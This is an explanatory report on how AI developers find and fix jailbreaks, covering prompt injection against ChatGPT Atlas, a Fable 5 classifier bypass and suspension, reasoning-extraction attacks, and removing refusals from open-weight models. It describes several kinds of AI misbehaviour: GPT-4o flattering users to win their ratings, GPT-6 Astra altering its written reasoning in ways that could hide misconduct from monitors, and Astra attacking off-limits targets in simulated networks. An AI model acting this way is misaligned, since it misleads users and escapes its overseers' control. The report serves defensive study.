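Of the three models, Fable 5 was the most robust and its successor the least. The decline between them was largest for persuasion, the simpler of the two attacks. Customers who assume that a newer version must be safer, or who rely on tests of the previous one, could therefore be misled.

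But Franco's attacking model also changed between the rounds, and a better attacker could explain some of the decline. He argues that a better attacker would have raised success rates about equally for both kinds of attack, whereas the gap was very large for persuasion and modest for branching search. This argument is not conclusive, because a branching search gives even a poor attacker many chances, so skill may matter more when the attacker has only one. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. He claims only that robustness fell, not by how much.

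The comparison is also complicated by Fable 5 returning nothing to 44 percent of attempts. When Franco excluded these, the branching search succeeded almost as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, and he concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from declining to engage. An empty reply still prevents harm as well as a refusal does, but a model that often returns nothing may also fail honest users. Franco tested only harmful requests, so his study didn't measure how often that happens.

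Each model had its own weak areas. Attempts to get help with phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 but almost never against either Fable model. Attempts involving psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6 percent of the time against Fable 5.1. That model resisted the branching search on child safety better than Fable 5 did, with the success rate falling from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. If Anthropic had worked specifically on child safety, the work did not protect the model in other areas.

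These results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5. Franco's branching search wrote new attacks for each request, so an attack could succeed without working on any other request. Most of the successes were also outside the areas that FAR.AI tested. On cybersecurity, which both studies covered, the branching search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6 percent of the time. Franco also says that he did not model the filters and monitoring that surround a model in a real product, so his success rates may be higher than an attacker would achieve there.

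### From a report to a fix

Some developers pay for jailbreaks through bug bounties, which software companies have long used to reward people who report flaws. Anthropic's paid test of its prototype filters was one. OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks the day it released GPT-5.5. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI describing a "public" programme for universal jailbreaks, although researchers had to be invited or have an application accepted to take part.

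Paying only for universal jailbreaks directs researchers towards the failures that would help a serious attacker most, and spares the developer from paying for thousands of isolated bad answers. But a researcher who finds a narrower weakness has little financial reason to report it, even if someone else could later build on it. Selecting the participants limits how many people learn about dangerous methods, but it may also exclude a skilled newcomer who would have found something the usual testers missed.

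With ordinary software, a researcher typically reports a flaw privately and publishes the details once the maker has fixed it. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a study of how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that publishing a jailbreak after one company has fixed it could still expose another company's users. Timm and colleagues found that some of their building blocks worked on both of the models they broke.

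FAR.AI published its results without the details that would let a reader repeat the attacks. Before publication, it sent the full report to the leading developers so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Governments, safety institutes and established researchers can request a copy. This is a sensible compromise, but it means most readers must trust the testers' account of their findings.

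When someone reports a jailbreak to OpenAI, the company tries to reproduce it, blocks it and tests again. It prioritizes jailbreaks that still work in long tasks with tools, where the model could do the most damage. A team is ready to respond to reports after launch, and some outside testers keep testing during that time. A serious report can also lead a developer to withdraw access altogether, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

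Blocking a reported attack is easier than removing the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording, and many of the rewritten versions worked on Grok and Gemini. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers can block more than the original wording by training a filter on many variations of a reported attack. To find out whether a fix works beyond the reported attack, outside testers need to try new versions of the jailbreak on the corrected system, which requires a working copy of the final safeguards.

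## The record of models in service

OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT‑4o about five days after starting to release it, and in June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. These cases prove that a developer can repair or withdraw a model people already use, and they show how long it takes. They are not evidence of how often repairs work, because companies choose which ones to describe and may never hear about the failures. Most of the details also come from the company that made the repair, so a case is more convincing when someone outside the company could check it.

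### GPT-4o: a fault that users could see

OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT‑4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version had passed the usual checks, including a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like it. That trial was a poor test for flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and a model that has learned to please people in the moment will probably do well in a test of whether they are pleased. In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, scores from the training judge could similarly rise while the model got worse.

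Users noticed the flattery almost immediately and posted examples online. OpenAI monitored this feedback and its own usage data over the weekend, then edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements, such as better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

Unusually, outsiders could confirm both the fault and the fix, because anyone could ask ChatGPT's opinion of a bad business idea before and after the rollback. Users would be much less likely to expose a weakness that appears only when an expert asks for help with a weapon. Few would find it by chance, and those looking for it might not report it.

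Outsiders could not check OpenAI's explanation of the cause in the same way. The company promised to add tests for flattery and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the quantitative results are good.

### Atlas: a fix that users cannot check

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Anyone who controls text that the agent reads, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, can attempt prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company searched for such attacks and then updated the agent.

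OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, and gave it a simulator to practise on. When the attacker submitted a draft attack, the simulator ran the agent as though it had come across the text during its work. The attacker then received a full record of the agent's actions and private reasoning, and could revise the draft and try again several times. This record is much more useful than learning only that a draft failed, especially when the attack has to steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The reasoning might show that the agent nearly complied, or what made it suspicious. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users, and hopes that having access to it will help the company find weaknesses before outsiders do.

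In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained a new checkpoint on the attacks that worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, since a successful attack can reveal gaps in the monitoring or the agent's safety instructions as well as in its weights. The company plans to use any attacks by real criminals that it finds in the same process.

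The announcement does not report success rates before or after the update, how long the fix took, or whether the new checkpoint had become worse at legitimate tasks. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that neither its human red team nor outside reports had found. That would be an advantage, but it is the company's own claim, and Atlas users cannot tell which weaknesses were fixed. Similar retraining of Google's Gemini had helped much more against some attacks than others, and the Atlas update may have been just as uneven.

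OpenAI's advice to users suggests that it still takes the risk seriously. The company recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible, giving it narrow instructions, and checking what it is about to do before confirming. These precautions limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compares to scams aimed at people.

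### Claude Fable 5: released on Tuesday, suspended on Friday

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the request was answered by Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

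Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk "dual-use" work, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, is part of a security tester's job but also useful to criminals. Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other available models can also find, and benign work includes fixing known flaws. The classifiers were meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. As a safety margin, they also blocked a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

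Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get around these safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the crisis to a phone call from Jassy. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, may not have acted on its own initiative. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico report in which a person familiar with the discussions said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

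On Friday, June 12, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. He argued in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem. By evening the Commerce Department had imposed export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

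### How serious the bypass was

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

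If this is right, the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. The bypass could still have been harmful, because a technique that gets past a filter on an easy problem might also work on a harder one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the advanced abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. An outsider could confirm this only by trying the technique on problems that weaker models cannot solve.

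The government's public case was thinner. CNAS reports that officials attributed the warning to a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. CNAS says researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, but it calls the severity contested. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. That would have made the problem much more urgent, but it is unclear what evidence the officials had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said nobody in the White House had raised it with the company.

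Two government bodies tested Fable 5's safeguards, and their results are public mainly through Anthropic. The company says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. According to Anthropic's safety report, cited by CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both findings can be true, since experts can break safeguards that are stronger than any before them. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

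### What the White House asked for

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior official who called the export controls a "last resort" after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Someone who knew Anthropic's side of the events told Fortune that officials had abruptly set a 90-minute deadline for taking the model offline, and had not warned of a national security threat before then.

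The two accounts are closer than they sound. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first contacted Amodei around noon on Friday and that he joined the discussions about an hour and a quarter later. The controls came that evening, so the dispute lasted an afternoon for Anthropic, and the 24 hours of talks in some headlines must include time that officials spent conferring among themselves.

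The White House's main request, that Anthropic voluntarily withdraw the model, was costly but feasible. Anthropic could take the model offline at once, as it showed the same day. It could not keep serving Americans while shutting out foreigners, because it had no working nationality check. CNAS says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, but an immediate fix was not possible, since the repair took more than two weeks. CNAS and Anthropic agree that every model is vulnerable in principle, so no developer could have guaranteed that no further bypass existed. The published accounts do not show that officials demanded such a guarantee.

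### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. The first response took hours, as it had with GPT‑4o. But OpenAI could restore an acceptable earlier version of the same model, while Anthropic had to train a new classifier and satisfy the government before it could restore access.

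Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that what occasionally gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure is for a known attack, which is the easiest kind to stop. The company does not say how many attempts it made or how well the classifier handles altered versions of the technique. It says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

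The fix may have prevented very little harm. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and it was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. A user blocked by the new classifier might have received much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards intervened. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was minor, the new classifier's main benefit was to return Fable 5 to service, and programmers got more false positives as a result. If the technique could have reached more dangerous abilities, the fix was much more valuable.

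### A scale for the next dispute

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to grade jailbreaks. It has drafted a scale with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and as Quartz (2026) reported, Amazon is among the companies helping to develop it. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster, with severe results if misused |
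| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance when a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends and assessors record it as level 0, however broad or easy it is.

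Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak today would rate as level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But it also lets a jailbreak's rating fall without any repair if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The rule also favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's examples gave attackers no ability they lacked, so the bypass would probably have been rated level 0.

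CNAS proposes similar criteria but adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and extended tasks. The proposals differ more in who does the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge the risk themselves. That would have helped more in June than any choice of criteria, because the two sides disagreed about what the bypass could do and could not have settled that with a scale until someone they both trusted had tested it.

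Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start introducing preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

### Loosening the filters

The June repair made Fable 5's filters stricter, but most of the changes Anthropic has announced since make them more permissive. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon and the company did not yet have a precise filter. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

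Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a better classifier on August 7, 59 days after the launch. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's own tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework. It still handed questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to the weaker model, which made it unsuitable for professional drug research.

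The 85 percent drop in interventions measures convenience rather than safety. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no rate for the ones the classifier misses. A filter could intervene that much less often by becoming more precise or by becoming more lenient, and the figure alone does not show which happened.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, with new weights and revised cybersecurity filters. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports Anthropic's claim that false positives fell by 60 percent. Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The filters still block searches in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the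 source code.

The new policy comes close to permitting the behaviour that led to the suspension in June. When the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, its automated attacker got the model to find known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count these results as failures because its policy now permits this behaviour. Anthropic does not say whether Amazon's examples also involved source code. If they did, Anthropic blocked the behaviour in June and decided by September that most of it was acceptable. The number of successful jailbreaks can therefore fall between two versions without the safeguards getting stronger, so a fair comparison has to apply the same definition of harm to both.

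Anthropic ran one comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on cybersecurity. An automated attacker had up to 400 calls to reach a harmful goal, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards stopped it. Ordinary software checked whether it had achieved the goal. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5 did.

Outside testers hired by Anthropic also found the new safeguards hard to break. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers produced a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model, but Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much unaided. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. These outside results are useful, though Anthropic published them in its own report.

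### The same questions before and after

A better way to judge updates is to ask successive versions of a service the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, did this with the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. A well-known jailbreak got answers from GPT-4 78 percent of the time in March and 31 percent in June. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded 100 percent of the time in March and still 96 percent in June. When sensitive questions were asked without a jailbreak, the share GPT-4 answered fell from 21 percent to 5 percent, while the share GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2 percent to 8 percent. GPT-4 also became much worse at recognising prime numbers. These models are long obsolete, but the study showed early on that an update could improve one aspect of safety while other behaviour got worse.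 The comparison was possible only because OpenAI kept both versions of each model available.

Anthropic's system card gives similar figures for its 2026 models. The tests used single requests in seven languages, without the classifiers that protect the models in service. "With the chat prompt" means with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
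|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | 96.94 | 94.67 |
| Harmful requests handled safely, with the chat prompt | 99.54 | 99.53 |
| Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | 0.01 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused, with the chat prompt | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Without a system prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model handled badly rose from 3.06 to 5.33 percent, well outside the margins of error. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but still gave practical details. The difference disappeared when the model was given the chat prompt. A business building its own product on the model without such a prompt would lack this protection but still have Anthropic's classifiers.

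Franco's tests suggest the same. He found Fable 5.1 easier to persuade than Fable 5, but could not rule out that the difference came from improvements in his attacking model. Anthropic's own reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Fable 5 to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as a historical exercise. This makes it more likely that a change in the model explains at least part of Franco's result.

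OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less likely to violate safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious warnings, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. But Astra was also much better at controlling its written reasoning, which is a drawback because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs of misconduct. For reasoning of a certain length, Astra followed instructions to alter it 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. If the warnings depended on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because misconduct had become harder to detect. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

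Astra did less well in an outside test. The UK's AI Security Institute put the models in simulated networks to see whether they would attack targets outside their assignment. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the testers stated that anything not on the list was off limits, so clearer instructions can partly make up for a change in the weights.

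In another setback, OpenAI found that the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they would refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated. The before-and-after tests were useful here because they revealed a loss that OpenAI could then try to repair.

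### Protecting hidden reasoning

The same release brought the largest improvement OpenAI has reported for any recent fix. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users see only a summary. Someone who obtained the full text could use it to train another model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported how often automated attackers could extract this reasoning. IT之家 also gives the results for a second type of attack. The figures are average success rates in percent.

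| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9 | 0.9 |

The test was demanding because the attackers adapted to the system's replies. The results pool six attacking models, but the average is unlikely to hide a very successful one. If each made the same number of attempts and one was responsible for every success against the new system, that model would still have extracted earlier reasoning only 1.2 percent of the time.

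It is harder to tell from the figures which change worked, because OpenAI compared an old model with old safeguards to a new model with new ones. It had trained the new model to refuse these requests and added classifiers to catch them. It had also changed its programming interface, which now ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone alters an earlier message. Ordinary software can enforce this rule every time, which may explain why attacks on earlier reasoning became 270 times less successful, while attacks on current reasoning, where the rule helps less, became about 25 times less successful.

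According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to the older GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the test on that model would show how much the safeguards help without new weights.

People had already tried to steal this reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an effort that began quietly on July 1, 2026, and peaked on July 24 and 25, when over 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by July 28, almost four weeks after it began but only three days after the peak. This suggests that an attacker who keeps the volume low has much more time. OpenAI did not disclose how many of the requests succeeded.

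Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported them privately. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers retried the same attacks, which no longer worked. Unlike the Atlas update, these fixes have some outside confirmation, but only against attacks the companies already knew about.

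## Experiments on changing the weights of open models

Anthropic's new classifier protected Fable 5 because every request to the model passed through Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone could have run the model without the classifier and trained it to stop refusing. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside it, and many honest deployers will use it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that anyone with the weights can easily turn the filter off. Only safeguards inside the weights are sure to be in every copy, so researchers have tested how hard those are to remove.

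### Why refusals come off easily

In each step of fine-tuning, an algorithm shows the model a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that ordinary safeguards had broken down after only a few steps.

Safety training seems to be fragile because it changes little of what a model knows. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. On this account, a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon still has whatever it learned about weapons in pre-training, so an attacker only has to make it stop refusing.

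Some developers also try to remove the knowledge from a finished model through further training, which researchers call unlearning. This has not held up much better. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when all the examples are harmless. Suppose Larch, the invented company, publishes its model and a law firm fine-tunes it on old contracts. The firm could weaken the refusals without noticing. If Larch later published a safer checkpoint, the firm would have to fine-tune that too, and might weaken it in the same way.

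### How much the safeguards hold back

A developer that tests only the version it plans to release learns little about what the model could do without its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI published software that measures the difference the safeguards make. It tests a model as released, removes the safeguards using other researchers' published methods, and tests the model again.

Ideally, the test would consist of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but publishing such a collection would itself be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measure two things separately and multiply them:

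effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP's nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless, but they test expert knowledge close to what someone would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Compliance is the share of about 1,100 openly harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. The safety gap is the increase in accuracy times compliance when the safeguards are removed.

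Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of requests about biological weapons before their refusal behavior was removed, and with up to 95 percent afterwards. Their accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if refusal is separate from what a model knows. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest.

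If removal raised compliance from 5 to 95 percent in both of these models, the product would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 in the smallest, a gap of about 0.50, and from 0.04 to 0.81 in the largest, a gap of about 0.77. The gap may grow faster with model size than these figures show, because the smallest model's 55 percent on WMDP's biology questions may reflect little real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on those questions.

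With their safeguards in place, most of the larger models looked no more dangerous than the small ones because, although they knew more, they also refused more reliably. A developer that tested only the intact models would have missed the growing gap. Removing the safeguards doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worse. One removal method made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in the larger models, but another made almost no difference.

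The product is a crude measure. A model that passes a multiple-choice test may still be unable to guide someone through a real project. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the measure would overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Both model families date from 2024 and had only ordinary safety training. The results show how little that training protects a downloaded model, but leave open whether a developer could do better by preparing for tampering.

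### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prepare a model for tampering with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer simulates several fine-tuning attacks on the model and measures how far each attacked version has regained the forbidden ability. An algorithm then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. The training looks for the weights θ that give

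min over θ of λ₁ × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR grows as the attacked model becomes more dangerous, and E averages it over the attacks used in training. L_retain grows as the unattacked model loses its ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ (lambda) set how much each term counts. Without L_retain, the developer could keep L_TR low by replacing the weights with random numbers, which would make the model useless.

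TAR's formula resembles the one that Mądry and colleagues used for images, except that the attack changes the model's weights rather than a picture. TAR also averages over a limited set of attacks instead of searching for the worst one.

TAR's success depended heavily on the choice of its tamper-resistance loss, L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's errors, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. The effect lasted longer when they rewarded the model for being close to guessing after an attack, with its predictions spread over many possible words. They tested the resulting model against up to 26 attacks, many of them absent from the training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps, far more than 12 other safeguards did.

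Later tests by other groups were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train. They also cite two groups who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found this weakness in both TAR and SEAM, a newer method that aims to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker.

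*Open Technical Problems* reports this pattern across the whole field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other groups test the defences, the best last for only several hundred training steps, which cost an attacker very little. These figures are closer than they look because each step covers many examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. But outsiders can also choose attacks that a defence was not trained against, and each defence has been trained against only a narrow class. Markasserithodi and colleagues saw the same weakness when they trained a model against jailbreaks from a single source.

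### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead removed dangerous text from the pre-training data. If a model never learns a subject, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. For safety, the researchers used the kind of biology covered by WMDP as a stand-in for knowledge about weapons.

A pre-training dataset contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter must use little computing per document. O'Brien and colleagues built one with two stages. Ordinary software first accepts every document that contains fewer than two terms from a technical word list, which is over 90 percent of them. A small language model then scores the rest and discards those too close to the forbidden subject. This second stage needed only about 0.83 percent as much computing as training the main model. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards every document with two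 or more listed terms. It removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main phase of pre-training and 9.4 percent from a short final phase, including many harmless ones.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, varying only how they filtered the training data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the forbidden biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

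To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on text about the subject that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training, such as circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A deployer like the law firm could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own documents without bringing back the dangerous knowledge.

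This is the most durable protection that anyone has demonstrated for an open-weight model, but an attacker can still overcome it at low cost. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the text would have to be.

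Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still draw answers from a text. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

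It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if its user could have found the same passage with a search engine. But human experts are better than novices at finding and combining information in their field, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the background knowledge would be less useful to an attacker even with web access. *Open Technical Problems* identifies no direct test of this in large models.

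Teaching a model falsehoods about a forbidden subject worked less well than leaving the subject out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite scientific papers to include errors and mixed these papers into the training data. This often increased the filtered models' scores on the subject, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary from the false papers, which helped them guess.

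Filtering training data doesn't work for every kind of bad behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have not consistently resisted tampering better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, which few documents contain, whereas it can learn to be rude from almost any source. This explanation fits the results, but they haven't tested it directly.

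### A contrary result from a larger model

The models in that experiment were small and had not been trained as chatbots. The best evidence on a larger model comes from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data and cut several biology collections roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had been trained on the full biology collections. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability, so the reduction had made no clear difference.

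The two studies don't necessarily conflict. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost completely, whereas the comparison with o4-mini mainly tests the effect of halving the material. A model trained on 500 mentions of a fact instead of 1,000 may learn it just as well. O'Brien and colleagues also compared models that were otherwise alike, while gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differed in many ways. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that the effect of filtering may depend on the details of how developers do it, and notes that they seldom publish those details.

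*Open Technical Problems* raises the possibility that larger models need more thorough data filtering because they learn more from each example, and that they could work out dangerous facts from harmless text. To test this, a developer would have to train two large models that differ only in their training data, which would be very expensive.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer that can't be sure of its safeguards can test what its model would do without them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like it from scratch.

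OpenAI first trained an open model to stop refusing unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on these requests fell almost to zero, and it kept its performance on a difficult science test. OpenAI then used its best methods to train separate versions to excel at biology and at hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser. It did not release any of these versions.

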